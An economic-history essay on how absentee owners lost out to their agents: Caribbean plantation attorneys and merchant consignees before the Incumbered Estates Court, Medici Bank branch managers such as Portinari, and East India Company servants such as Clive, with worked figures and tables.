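A London merchant could threaten an owner's title more than an attorney could. In 1860 John and James Leith, planters in Tobago, agreed to send at least two-thirds of the produce of eight estates to a merchant named Chambers, to whom they already owed money. He would use the proceeds to cover first the interest on his mortgages, then supplies, freight, insurance and bills from the island, and finally the principal of the debt. If the Leiths left the island, they had to appoint an attorney whom Chambers approved. An owner who signed such terms and moved to England would have had a manager who also needed to please the owner's creditor.

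Chambers's agreement survives in Reginald Cust's court reports, *Supplement to Cust’s West Indian Estates* (1874). Cust was an assistant commissioner of the West Indian Incumbered Estates Court, which sat in Westminster and sold indebted plantations much as its Irish counterpart sold indebted estates. The colonies joined one by one, from St Vincent in 1857 to Dominica and Nevis in 1867, but Barbados did not join.

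When an estate sold for less than its debts, the court normally put the consignee ahead of mortgage lenders, even if their loans were older. Suppose an estate sold for £5,000 when its owner owed £4,000 on a mortgage and £3,500 to his consignee. The owner would get nothing whichever creditor came first. If the mortgage came first, the lender would recover the full £4,000 and the consignee £1,000. Under the court's rule, the consignee would recover the full £3,500 and the lender only £1,500.

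James Fleming, the chief commissioner, compared the merchant's claim to salvage, the reward for saving a ship. He reasoned that without yearly supplies, cultivation would stop and the land would lose most of its value, so the merchant's advances preserved the property that secured the mortgage. W. W. Mackeson, a barrister who had practised in Jamaica, countered that a merchant could gain such a claim only by agreement, and that no custom in the islands gave him one. Fleming replied that the court had followed the rule from the start and that merchants had relied on it when they lent money.

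| Case | Estate and sale price | Paid first | Ranked behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leith, 1865 | Several estates in Tobago | Mortgage lenders | Merchant whose deed accepted their earlier claims |
| Blair, 1869 | Lambkin Hill and Bagnold's Spring Pen, Jamaica, £918 | Merchant owed £4,888 | £1,000 mortgage |
| Edwards, 1870 | Comfort Hall, Antigua, £800 | Merchants | Manager who claimed £249 16s 5d |
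| Eales, 1870 | Longville, Jamaica, £1,820 | The latest merchant | Mortgage originally for £900 |

The rule gave attorneys dangerous power over absent owners. Fleming held that anyone lawfully in possession of an estate, including a manager, could appoint a consignee and give him the same rights. An attorney who overspent could therefore run up a debt that ranked ahead of his employer's mortgage. In another case of 1870, over the Osborn family's estate in Antigua, the court held that a consignee who was owed a balance could have the estate sold. An owner could therefore lose his land through an attorney's bad management, even if the attorney never tried to take it.

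The attorney did not necessarily profit from this. Henry Bourne managed Comfort Hall from 1853 to 1865 and said he had spent nearly £250 of his own money to keep it going. Fleming ruled that Bourne was only the owner's agent and that the merchants had to be paid before him. The merchants received the roughly £150 that remained of the £800 after costs and other charges.

The merchants often lost as well. In the Blair case, the owner's debt to his consignee, Roberts, grew from £3,196 at the end of 1857 to £4,487 three years later. Roberts eventually had first claim on £918 from the sale, less costs. He had earned interest and commission in the meantime, but he could not have recovered a fifth of his balance from the sale.

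### Debt, emancipation and cheaper sugar

The owner of the two estates in the Blair case, a former London merchant named Geddes, had moved to Jamaica in 1850 and managed them himself, so his deep debts can't be blamed on an attorney. Planters had also been losing estates to debt long before slavery ended. A report of 1792 counted 177 Jamaican estates sold to pay debts in the previous twenty years and another 92 in the hands of creditors. In 1807 Jamaica's Assembly reported that planters had abandoned 65 estates within five or six years. Planters dominated the Assembly and wanted help from London, so they had reason to stress their distress, but it would have been hard for them to invent sales and abandonments.

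Heavy debts could outlast several generations of managers. Donovans, an estate in Antigua, was placed under a court-appointed receiver in 1816. It was still in receivership in 1865, when the merchants to whom it owed more than £5,000 asked for a sale. Nobody had received anything as its owner for many years. Getting the receiver's accounts approved cost £150 a year. At that rate, the total over 49 years would have been £7,350, more than the merchants were still owed.

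An attorney's pay was modest compared with such burdens. Agent-run estates in Smith and Forster's study brought in an average of £9,092 a year. A 6 per cent commission on that would have been about £546, roughly the interest on a debt of £11,000 at 5 per cent. A 10 per cent fall in the price of sugar would have cost the estate £909. Sugar prices began a long decline in the 1790s, according to the historian Kathleen Mary Butler, quoted by Campbell. Butler adds that few planters in the British West Indies had debt-free estates by 1820. As in Ireland, managers may have helped to create some of that debt.

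Emancipation then removed the forced labour that every estate depended on. From 1834 most formerly enslaved people in Jamaica had to work as "apprentices" for their old masters, and full freedom came in 1838. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, reports that Jamaican planters received £6 million in compensation and that magistrates took over the power to punish workers. An attorney such as Jackson at Montpelier now had to pay wages to people who could leave. If Higman is right that attorneys had kept output high by coercion, then emancipation took away much of their value to owners.

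In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the lower duty on sugar from British colonies. West Indian planters then had to compete in Britain with planters in Cuba and Brazil, who still used enslaved labour. This hurt resident and absentee planters alike.

Jamaica's decline began before emancipation and the new duties, so they cannot fully explain it. Campbell reports that the island's sugar exports fell from 150,000 hogsheads in 1805 to 86,000 in 1833. But the later fall in estate values was extreme. From its first sale to 1874, the Incumbered Estates Court sold about 155 estates for £249,015, an average of roughly £1,600. That is less than a fifth of what an average agent-run estate on St Vincent had brought in each year before emancipation. The comparison exaggerates the general fall, because the court's estates were among the worst in the islands and a third were no longer cultivated. Even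 so, attorneys had run most of St Vincent's estates when they were productive, so they are a poor explanation for a collapse that came after slavery and the protected market had ended.

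## Did branch managers bring down the Medici Bank?

Caribbean attorneys usually earned a commission on the crop, so they lost nothing when a plantation lost money. The Medici family of Florence made the foreign branch managers of its bank share the risk by requiring each to invest in his branch and paying him a share of the profit instead of a salary. Giovanni di Bicci de' Medici founded the bank in 1397, and for much of the 15th century it was the largest in Europe. By 1492 only its branches in Florence, Rome and Lyon were left, and in 1494 the bank collapsed.

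The standard history is Raymond de Roover's *The Rise and Decline of the Medici Bank* (1963), which draws on the family's contracts, letters and account books. De Roover put much of the blame on branch managers and on the men in Florence who failed to control them. Machiavelli wrote in the 16th century that the managers behaved like princes. Florence Edler de Roover notes in *Francesco Sassetti and the Downfall of the Medici Banking House* (1943) that Adam Smith also blamed the managers and used the case to argue that rulers make bad merchants.

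Richard Goldthwaite, in *The Medici Bank and the World of Florentine Capitalism* (1987), writes that the bank's main business was foreign exchange, which had grown out of international trade, so it was not a bank in the modern sense. The Church forbade interest on loans, so the Medici dealt in bills of exchange, which were orders to pay money in another city and currency at a later date. In July 1441 the Venice branch bought a bill payable in Bruges at 54½ groats (Flemish coins) per ducat. When the bill fell due two months later, the Bruges branch collected the groats and used them to buy a bill on Venice at 51½ groats per ducat. After four months, the Venice branch had about 106 ducats for every 100 it had paid. If the second rate had also been 54½, it would have made no profit. Each deal depended on someone reliable in the other city.

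### One bank, many partnerships

Earlier Florentine banks such as the Peruzzi had been single partnerships that paid salaries to their staff abroad. *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici and colleagues, 2016) compares the Medici Bank to a modern holding company. Each branch was a separate partnership with its own capital and books, and the Florence partnership usually held most of the capital. In 1451 it held 72 per cent of the 15,000 florins invested in Bruges and 80 per cent of the 6,000 invested in London.

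In 1455 a Milanese merchant, Damiano Ruffini, sued the Bruges branch over nine badly packed bales of wool he had bought from the London branch. Tommaso Portinari, who worked at Bruges, testified that the two branches were legally separate. The judge rejected the claim against Bruges but left Ruffini free to sue the manager in London.

That same year the Medici renewed their contract with Alessandro Martelli, the manager in Venice. Martelli invested 2,000 of the branch's 14,000 ducats, a seventh of the capital, and was to receive a fifth of the profit. The table shows how he would have fared in good and bad years if he bore losses in the same proportion. In the last row, he has only his 2,000 ducats to cover his losses.

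| Result for the year | Martelli | The Medici |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of 5,000 ducats | +1,000 | +4,000 |
| Loss of 5,000 ducats | –1,000 | –4,000 |
| Loss of 20,000 ducats | –2,000 | –18,000 |

The contract gave Martelli good reason to avoid ordinary losses, since a bad year could cost him half his investment. It was less effective at discouraging very large risks. Suppose he could make a loan to a prince with a three in four chance of earning 5,000 ducats and a one in four chance of losing 20,000. The branch would lose 1,250 ducats on average. But because the Medici would have to cover most of the 20,000 loss, they would lose 1,500 on average while Martelli would gain 250. A manager who cared only about money would therefore make the loan.

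The extra share of profit cost the owners a lot. Under the Lyon contract of 1466, the Medici supplied 66 per cent of the capital and took 40 per cent of the profit. Fazzini and colleagues found the branch's accounts for its first year, which show a net profit of 8,493 écus. The Medici's share was about 3,400 écus, some 2,200 less than they would have received if profit had been divided in proportion to capital. If the branch's debtors eventually paid, the Medici still earned 41 per cent on the 8,200 écus they had invested.

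### How Florence kept watch

The Medici used contract restrictions as well as profit shares to control their managers. When Angelo Tani took over Bruges in the mid-1450s, his contract barred him from trading on his own account, writing insurance or accepting any gift worth more than £1 groat. (The pound groat was Flemish money, worth 5 florins in 1451.) He could spend no more than £20 groat a year on living expenses and £500 on wool or cloth. He could leave Bruges only for two nearby fairs and necessary business trips, and he could not sell foreign exchange on credit to princes or churchmen.

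The head office in Florence chose the branch's clerks, so they did not owe their posts to the manager. The manager wrote business letters to the firm and confidential ones to the Medici themselves, and every two or three years he travelled to Florence to report. The Medici could end a partnership at six months' notice. They also kept the books and the right to the bank's name, which made it harder for a dismissed manager to take the customers with him.

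Each manager also sent a balance sheet to Florence every year, and the general manager there was supposed to check it debt by debt. Lyon's balance sheet for 1467 lists 172 assets, with notes on when each debtor would pay, such as "will pay sooner or later". Nobles and senior churchmen owed the branch about 18,600 écus, although the Medici preferred not to lend to them. The branch had reserved 719 écus to cover bad debts and some unpaid wages. If the nobles and churchmen had failed to repay half their debts, the loss would have wiped out the year's profit. Florence could see how large these debts were but depended largely on people in Lyon to judge whether they would be repaid.

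These controls had failed before. Soon after the Venice branch opened in 1402, its manager broke his contract by lending to Germans, and the branch lost money. He ended up a pauper, and Giovanni sent him 20 florins out of charity. But the bank recovered and made its largest profits between 1435 and 1455, under Giovanni's son Cosimo and his general manager, Giovanni Benci.

### Sassetti's looser control

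Francesco Sassetti joined the Avignon branch as a junior employee in about 1438 and later managed Geneva. He returned to Florence in 1458 and became general manager. Florence Edler de Roover writes that Cosimo's son Piero and grandson Lorenzo trusted nobody more. Earlier general managers had reprimanded careless branch managers and summoned them to Florence. In her account, Sassetti gave branch managers much more freedom.

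Sassetti also had money in branches he was supposed to supervise. He had put up 12 per cent of the capital at Lyon and was entitled to nearly 22 per cent of the branch's profit. Fazzini and colleagues add that he owned 5,000 écus deposited there under another man's name. He therefore had a reason to want the branch to be sound, but also a reason not to question its profits. If he had insisted on setting aside a further 2,000 écus for bad debts in 1467, his own share of that year's profit would have fallen by about 430 écus.

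Piero, who took over when Cosimo died in 1464, tried to reduce the risks. He ordered the Milan branch to lend less, began to wind up the London branch and told the manager at Bruges not to lend to princes. But he was often bedridden with gout, and he died in December 1469. His son Lorenzo was more interested in politics. When Tani asked him to overrule Sassetti and restrict lending in London, Lorenzo replied that he did not understand such matters.

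### Portinari at Bruges

Tommaso Portinari began work at Bruges at 13. He became manager in 1465, after the death of Cosimo, who apparently distrusted him. Franke, in *Between status and spiritual salvation*, describes how Portinari cultivated the court of the dukes of Burgundy, who ruled the Low Countries. In May 1465 he obtained the right to collect the duty on English wool at Gravelines, for a rent of 16,000 francs. Three years later he negotiated a monopoly in Flanders on the sale of alum, a mineral that dyers used to fix colours. He also bought two galleys, which Piero told him to get rid of. The branch lost money on them through a poor sale, shipwreck and piracy.

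Other Florentines thought Portinari lived too grandly. He answered in March 1466 that he needed expensive clothes to attend the court, where competitors might otherwise take business that the Medici had started. In December 1469 he wrote to Piero that his recent marriage would improve the firm's credit in Bruges. Franke reads the letter as a plan to charge the upkeep of Portinari's wife to the firm, though Portinari added that he would pay whatever part Piero thought he owed. By June 1471 he had given £120 groat, equal to six years' living expenses under Tani's contract, to his parish church, which gave him its old choir as a private chapel. He may have used his own profits, so the gift is better evidence of his ambition than of theft.

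The branch's largest risk was its lending to Duke Charles the Bold, who came to power in 1467. Under Sassetti's influence, the firm lifted its ban on loans to princes in 1471. The partnership contract still capped Portinari's lending to Charles at £6,000 groat, twice the branch's capital in 1451. De Roover cites a memorandum in which Lorenzo put Charles's bad debts at £16,150. Another estimate is £9,500, but even that means Portinari had broken his contract.

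Bruges also took over the London branch's bad debts. In another memorandum, Lorenzo accused Portinari of moving all of London's business to Bruges except the profitable wool trade, which went to a separate partnership. Portinari owned 45 per cent of the wool partnership but only 27.5 per cent of the Bruges branch. He therefore gained an extra 175 florins, at his partners' expense, on every 1,000 of profit that went to the wool partnership instead of the branch, and saved the same amount on every 1,000 of losses that fell on the branch instead of the partnership. Lorenzo was in dispute with Portinari and had reason to make this arrangement look like a trick. He had also approved Portinari's schemes, and later admitted that he had done so because he did not understand them.

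Charles died in battle in January 1477 without repaying. Portinari then lent to his successor, Maximilian of Austria, who returned only a small part of the money. In 1478 Lorenzo ended the partnership and sent an agent named Ricasoli to audit the books. Portinari refused to return some deposits, saying the depositors had invested as partners. He also claimed that Tani was a full partner and had to share the losses, although Tani had never signed the contract. But Portinari had insisted that his books were accurate, so when Ricasoli settled the accounts, Portinari had to accept doubtful assets at the values he had given them.

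De Roover puts the losses at more than 70,000 florins, slightly more than the Medici had invested in all their branches and workshops in 1451. Even this figure assumes that most of the remaining assets were worth their book value. Portinari's 27.5 per cent share of such a loss would have been over 19,000 florins. He stayed in Bruges, where he did business on his own account and struggled with debt. He died poor in Florence in 1501, and his son refused the inheritance for fear of creditors' claims.

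Portinari captured far less than the Medici lost. He gained influence at court, a larger share of the wool profits and some years of comfortable living, but most of the missing money went to Charles.

Several historians think de Roover was too hard on Portinari. Franke cites Marc Boone's *Apologie d'un banquier médiéval* (1999) and Richard Walsh's work on Charles's Italian courtiers, which pay more attention to Portinari's role at court. She suggests that his local connections may explain the branch's earlier success, whereas Tani had trouble even with the language when he worked in London. The point is fair, since the Gravelines toll and the alum monopoly both depended on the duke's favour, and a banker who refused to lend to him might have lost them. That is a good reason to lend to Charles up to the limit, but it hardly justifies lending him thousands of pounds more.

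### London and Lyon

The London branch also lost its money to a ruler, but its manager had less choice. Florence's clothmakers needed English wool, and the Medici needed royal licences to export it, so they could hardly refuse when Edward IV asked for loans. When Tani arrived to inspect the books in 1467, the king owed £10,500 sterling, more than ten times the branch's capital in 1451. Tani reduced the debt, but the branch lent Edward more. It had also lent to Edward's Lancastrian opponents, many of whom died or lost their property in the Wars of the Roses. By 1478 the branch had lost 51,533 florins. Bruges had taken over some of these debts, so the two branches' losses overlap.

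At Lyon the problem was closer to fraud. The manager, Lionetto de' Rossi, reported large profits by underestimating how many of his loans had gone bad, and he borrowed from other banks to keep the branch going. Because he received a share of the profit, he had an obvious reason to overstate it. Sassetti, his partner and supervisor, did not find out until the branch was close to failure, but he managed to save it.

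### Princes, trade and family spending

In Milan the Medici themselves chose to lend to a ruler. Cosimo opened the branch there in 1452 or 1453 to serve his ally Francesco Sforza, the new duke, and the Sforza court eventually owed the branch 179,000 ducats. Goldthwaite thinks service to courts was probably the main reason for founding the Milan and Naples branches, and that excessive lending to courtiers and nobles did lasting damage to both. A manager in Milan who refused to lend to the Sforza would have defeated the purpose of his branch. The loans may have been worth more to the family than their recorded value, because Sforza's support helped the Medici keep power in Florence.

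De Roover also blamed a general decline in trade and banking. The Florentine bankers' guild shrank from 71 member banks in 1399 to 33 in 1460. Less English wool was reaching Italy, which made it harder for northern branches to send their earnings home. The price of gold was also rising, which hurt a bank that owed its depositors gold but collected some of its debts in silver. Florence Edler de Roover reports that the price of a gold florin in Florence's silver money rose about 10 per cent, from £5 18s in 1482 to £6 10s in 1490.

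Goldthwaite doubts that there was a general decline. He argues that the guilds had lost much of their economic role, so their membership is a poor measure of trade, and he counts nearly 140 other Florentine firms that did business in Lyon at some point in the last third of the century. He thinks the bank probably shrank because of bad management. The dates for Bruges also support him, since Charles's debts had ruined that branch before most of the recorded rise in gold. Still, a weaker wool trade may have made managers in the north more willing to take risks with princes.

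The family's own spending left the bank less able to survive bad loans. Fazzini and colleagues find that most of the bank's early profits went to buy land and buildings for family members. By Lorenzo's reckoning, the Medici spent an average of 17,467 florins a year between 1434 and 1471, or about 650,000 in total. Some of this money came from their land rather than the bank, and some bought political support that protected the business. But a tenth of the total would have covered most of the loss at Bruges. In 1478, a failed plot against Lorenzo led to war with the pope. He then also took 53,643 florins from the estate of two young cousins in his care and repaid only part of it.

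How much each cause contributed is uncertain, partly because the secret account books that record the whole bank's capital and profits survive only up to 1451. Portinari and de' Rossi clearly did great harm, but Sassetti and Lorenzo could have contained much of it by enforcing the limits in the two managers' contracts. No manager was responsible for the family's spending or its alliance with the Sforza.

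The bank finally fell for political reasons. A French army invaded Italy in 1494, the Medici fled Florence, and the new government seized the bank's remaining assets for its creditors. In Rome the manager, Giovanni Tornabuoni, was allowed to take over the branch, which owed more than it was owed. In 1513 Lorenzo's son Giovanni became Pope Leo X and asked what had happened to the 11,243 florins he had deposited there.

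## How did East India Company servants grow rich while the Company ran short of cash?

Unlike the Medici, who gave their branch managers a share of the profit, the English East India Company paid its employees in Asia, called servants, very little and let them trade for themselves. A royal charter of 1600 gave the Company the sole right to England's trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By the mid-18th century its shareholders held stock with a face value of £3.2 million. They met in a General Court, where anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, and elected 24 directors in London. The directors appointed the servants, who bought cotton, silk and other goods in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. Orders from London took six to eight months to reach them.

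### Five pounds a year

The Company's most junior servants, called writers, earned about £5 a year copying letters. Mentz (2018), in *Merchants and States*, finds that the Company still had plenty of applicants, because servants could run their own businesses alongside their official duties. By 1680 the Company had given up its own trade between Asian ports, known as the country trade, and its servants took over much of it. From Madras they traded with Bengal, Manila, Persia and China.

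This could make a man rich, but slowly. Elihu Yale, a governor of Madras, made more than £100,000 and wrote that his fortune had taken him nearly thirty years of patience. Most servants did much worse. Robert Cowan, the governor of Bombay, estimated in 1733 that only one man in 50 lived to return home and that only one in ten of those had a fortune, which would be one in 500 overall. He was probably exaggerating, but the risk of death was certainly high.

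The Company took a share of this trade through customs duties, set at Madras at 5 per cent of the value of imports. The directors were also willing to overlook a good deal. Edward Harrison, a director who had made his own fortune by private trade, told a correspondent in 1726 that "as a director in strictness I ought not to know" that the man was breaking his covenants, the written promises every servant made. Directors also had private interests, and used posts in India to reward friends and relatives. In 1703 the governor of Madras complained that they had sent him three times as many men as he needed.

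### Presents, passes and salt

In June 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey, and Clive replaced him with Mir Jafar. The Company's senior servants could now decide who ruled one of the richest provinces in India, and rulers paid them for it. A Commons committee later found that Clive had received about £234,000 in presents after the battle, more than twice what Yale had made in his whole career.

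Such payments soon became customary. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) describes how George Pigot, governor of Madras, owed much of his £300,000 fortune to a local nawab whom the Company had restored to power. Pigot's successor, Robert Palk, then asked the same nawab for 50,000 pagodas, about £20,000, arguing that he could not take less than Pigot. In 1764 the shareholders banned presents. According to *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012), the Company's council in Calcutta ignored the ban and took £114,000 when a new nawab succeeded in February 1765.

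Servants also abused the Company's exemption from duty. In 1717 the Mughal emperor had freed the Company's trade in Bengal from customs, and after Plassey its servants claimed the same privilege for their own trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco within the province. If an Indian merchant paid 100 for a load of salt and another 10 in duty, a servant with a Company pass could charge 5 less than him and still make 5 more in profit. Mir Kasim, who became nawab in 1760, tried to stop this, and the quarrel led to war. The Company defeated him and his allies at Buxar in 1764, but its shareholders bore much of the cost of a war that its servants had provoked for private profit.

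The directors sent Clive back to Bengal in 1765 to restore order. He set up a Society of Trade with a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco, and gave its 56 shares to about 60 senior men according to rank. He wanted to pay them so well that they would give up other private trade. Clive's own five shares brought him £21,000 in the first year. If the other shares did as well, the Society made about £235,000, which was more than the Company had been paying all its shareholders. The directors forbade the scheme in 1766, but Clive and the council did not wind it up until September 1768.

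Clive had more success with the army. Mir Jafar had given its officers double their usual field allowance after Plassey, and the directors wanted to end the doubling. Malcolm recounts in *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* that nearly 200 officers agreed to resign together in 1766, while a Maratha army of more than 50,000 was approaching. Each signed a bond to forfeit £500 if he took his commission back before the double allowance was restored. Civilians in Calcutta reportedly promised another £16,000 to support them. Clive refused to give way, arrested the leaders and used Indian troops to keep order.

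### How a servant could outvote his employers

Mir Jafar also gave Clive a *jagir*, a grant of revenue from land, worth about £30,000 a year. The Company held the land, a district near Calcutta, so it now had to pay rent to its own employee. Laurence Sulivan, the leading director, objected and stopped the payments in 1763.

Clive responded by buying votes. A shareholder had only one vote however much stock he owned, so Clive split his holding into lots of £500 and put them in the names of more than 220 people who would vote for him. Sulivan's side created another 160 votes in the same way. Clive's lots had a face value of about £110,000, or 3.4 per cent of the Company's stock, but they supplied nearly 16 per cent of the roughly 1,400 votes cast in March 1763. The method was cheap, because he could sell the stock after the election.

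Sulivan narrowly won that vote but lost the next. In 1764 the shareholders restored the jagir for ten years and made Clive governor of Bengal. Lenman and Lawson (1983), in *Robert Clive, the ‘Black Jagir’, and British Politics*, describe how Clive and his followers voted with the government in Parliament, and how the prime minister, George Grenville, helped him in the Company's elections. Veevers (2015), in *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia*, adds that Clive used a network of relatives to control the directors.

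Other servants who came home rich also bought stock and joined the "Bengal Squad", which voted with Clive. This weakened the Company's main threat against its servants, which was dismissal. A man dismissed in Calcutta after making his fortune could return to London and help elect directors who would leave him alone. Parliament investigated Clive, but in 1773 the Commons declined to condemn him and declared that he had done great services to the country.

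Robins estimates that Clive took about £400,000 home from Bengal. Clive told Parliament that he had not gained "a single shilling" from his second stay there. He gave up £70,000 to set up a fund for army invalids and widows, but he had the income from salt and an unusually good chance to speculate in the Company's stock.

### Servants' fortunes and shareholders' dividends

The historian P. J. Marshall estimated that Britons sent home an average of £555,000 a year in private wealth from Bengal between 1757 and 1784, or about £15.5 million in total (cited in Cuenca Esteban, 2006, *India's contribution to the British balance of payments, 1757-1812*). The table compares this estimate with the cost of the Company's dividends, which are percentages of its £3.2 million of stock.

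| Payment | £ a year |
|---|---|
| Private transfers from Bengal, 1757–84 | 555,000 |
| Dividend at 6 per cent (until 1766) | 192,000 |
| Dividend at 10 per cent (from 1766) | 320,000 |
| Dividend at 12½ per cent (1771–72) | 400,000 |

On average, the private fortunes exceeded even the highest dividend. But the £555,000 overstates what servants took from shareholders, because it includes independent merchants' earnings and the profits of lawful trade. Most of the rest came from Bengal's rulers, merchants and taxpayers, and much of it would never have reached the Company. Shareholders lost the part that the Company could have collected itself, plus whatever it spent on wars and disputes that its servants had caused, but nobody has a reliable figure for that loss.

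### From the revenue grant to the government loan

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces. Clive told the directors to expect a clear surplus of about £1.65 million a year, more than eight times the current dividend. He also told his agents in London to buy stock before the news arrived, and they paid just over £51,000 for stock with a face value of £30,000.

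The news reached London on 19 April 1766, when £100 of stock cost £165. Investors rushed to buy, and by Christmas the price was £223. In September the General Court raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent against the directors' wishes, and in May 1767 the shareholders voted to raise it again, to 12½ per cent. Parliament limited the dividend to 10 per cent, but the government also wanted a share of Bengal's revenue, and the Company had to promise it £400,000 a year.

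The stock reached £276 in December 1768. The following May, news reached London that a French fleet had entered the Indian Ocean and that Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, had invaded the Company's territory in the south. The price fell 16 per cent in a month. By then the government had agreed to let the dividend rise again in small steps. Returned servants in the General Court pressed for more, according to *The Company in Crisis* (2023), and in March 1771 the dividend reached 12½ per cent after all.

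The Company owed dividends in London in pounds but collected its revenue in Bengal in rupees. Shipping so much silver out of the province was impractical, so the Company spent the surplus on Bengal goods and hoped to sell them in London. It hired a record 33 ships for the 1768–69 season. The plan worked only if revenue remained after the Company paid its armies and if European buyers wanted that much cloth.

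Servants made the Company's cash shortage worse by sending their savings home. A servant who wanted to send 100,000 rupees home could pay them into the Calcutta treasury and receive a bill of exchange on the Company in London for about £11,000. The Company could afford this if it used his rupees to buy goods that sold. If its officials spent them on soldiers instead, it owed the money but had no goods to sell. The directors therefore limited the bills in 1768 and 1769, but *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) reports that by the summer of 1771 they realised their servants had far exceeded the limits. Servants who sent home the proceeds of presents this way became the Company's creditors.

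A banking panic in June 1772 made it hard to borrow, and the Company asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and held the dividend at 6 per cent until the Company repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year required shareholders to own £1,000 of stock for a year before they could vote, which made Clive's method of splitting stock slower and more expensive. The act also created a governor-general of Bengal with a salary of £25,000. It forbade servants to take presents and barred senior officials and revenue collectors from private trade.

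### What caused the shortage?

| Demand on the Company's cash | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from India due in London | over £1.2 million | Servants and others sending money home |
| Payments promised to the government | £400,000 a year | The Treasury |
| Dividends above the old 6 per cent | £128,000 to £208,000 a year | Shareholders |
| Unsold tea | 15 million pounds in weight | Nobody |

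The figure for the bills comes from Adam Smith, who thought a company of merchants was unfit to govern. The figure for the tea comes from *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, an online history. It attributes the stockpile to lost sales in America, where about 85 per cent of the tea was smuggled from the Dutch. At 2 shillings a pound, the unsold tea would have been worth £1.5 million, slightly more than the government loan.

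Four years of payments to the government would have come to £1.6 million, and four years of extra dividends to at least £512,000. Together they would have been one and a half times the loan. The Company could probably have paid its servants' bills if it had not promised so much to the government and its shareholders. War costs are harder to measure, but they absorbed much of the surplus Clive had forecast.

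The servants were still partly responsible for the other causes. Clive's forecast had encouraged the promises, returned servants had voted for the higher dividends, and the private trade in salt had led to one of the wars. But the shareholders had voted for dividends out of income the Company did not yet have, and the directors had been right to resist them.

### What people in Bengal paid

The people of Bengal paid for most of this, whoever ended up with the money. Robins reports that Clive's Society of Trade doubled the price of salt. The Company also stopped paying for much of what it took. According to Cuenca Esteban's figures for 1762–75, it shipped Indian goods worth £747,000 a year to London, valued at Indian ports, and sent back goods, stores and silver worth only £376,000. Tax revenue covered most of the difference, so Indians in effect paid for their own exports.

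In 1770 a famine killed between 1 million and 10 million people in Bengal. The estimates vary so widely because nobody had counted the population. Drought destroyed the crops, but the Company kept collecting revenue. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He wrote that the net revenue of 1771 had still exceeded that of 1768 because officials had kept it up by force.

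In *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, Nogues-Marco uses the Company's budgets to measure what its rule cost India from 1757 to 1858. She counts oppressive land taxes, spending on the imperial army and administration, and exports for which India received nothing, and concludes that there was a real drain of wealth. All of these would have continued even if every servant had been honest. An honest collector might have sent more of a starving village's taxes to the shareholders, but the village would have paid just as much.

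### Was private trade a good bargain for the Company?

Some scholars think letting servants trade for themselves was a sensible way to run a company from the other side of the world. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and the bonds servants signed before leaving served little purpose.

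Private trade could deter theft in the same way as a steward's high salary. Suppose a servant makes £500 a year from it and could earn £100 in England. Dismissal would cost him £4,000 over ten years, so embezzling £200 would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing both the money and the post were below about 5 per cent. The loss of a £5 annual salary would hardly deter him. Private trade therefore both pays him and gives him a reason to stay honest, and it costs the Company little as long as he trades in goods it does not want.

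In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, Erikson and Bearman (2006) find another benefit of private trade by studying the captains of the Company's ships. The captains could carry some goods of their own and often overstayed in Asia to trade between its ports. They found new markets and carried news of prices from one region to another. In *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, Erikson (2014) attributes the Company's success to its policy of letting employees pursue their own business.

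No captain recorded his illicit trade in the ship's log, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They classed a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for that season and returned to a port it had already visited, excluding simple trips back and forth between two ports. By this measure, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 involved private trade. When they removed these voyages from the map of the Company's routes in 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network split in two. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage. But a long voyage with repeated stops is likely to connect more ports than a short one, whatever the captain's motive, so the method is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. Captains on the suspect voyages did tend to know more of the regions they visited, which supports the idea that they were trading privately.

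The arrangement also cost the Company money, because it hired its ships and paid fees when they returned late. These fees may have reached 36 per cent of its profits in some seasons. Erikson and Bearman point out that the directors saw the captains' delays as misconduct and repeatedly tried to stop them, so any benefit was largely accidental.

The case for letting servants trade privately before 1757 is fairly good. The Company attracted capable men on low salaries, and Mentz describes its stock as a safe investment with a steady dividend of 6 per cent. This suggests that the servants were not ruining the shareholders, though the shareholders may have received less than they could have.

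The case is much weaker after Plassey, because Hejeebu's mechanism depended on the post being worth more than anything a servant could take in a single year, and conquest ended that. The servant in the example would lose £4,000 if dismissed, but a present the size of Palk's would bring him £20,000. Even if dismissal were certain, he would gain £16,000 unless the Company could recover the money, and a man with friends in the General Court had little reason to fear that. Private trade had also become more harmful, because servants could now use the Company's soldiers and tax exemptions against their competitors.

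### The Dutch alternative

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, kept much of the trade between Asian ports for itself and tried to stop its servants from competing. It ran this trade from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman think this central control did lasting harm, because officials in Batavia relied on existing profits and were slow to pursue new opportunities such as direct trade with China.

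Nierstrasz doubts that the two companies differed so much. Both paid low salaries and expected their servants to make money in other ways. The Dutch Company banned private trade most firmly where it could offer its servants other ways to profit. In Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which it largely controlled, they could profit from governing and often preferred to work there even without the right to trade. On the south-east coast of India, where it had only trading posts, the Company was more willing to give senior men trading privileges. It relaxed more of its rules from the 1740s, as it ran short of capital.

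The bans were hard to enforce because the senior men who were supposed to apply them wanted a share of the trade. Servants of both companies hid their dealings and often destroyed their letters. Eventually the Dutch Company tried to recover some of the gains by taxing them. It kept lists of what each post was worth, including unofficial income, and asked a newly promoted man for a quarter to a half of what he expected to make in his first year. This brought in cash but also gave him a reason to make money from the post as quickly as possible.

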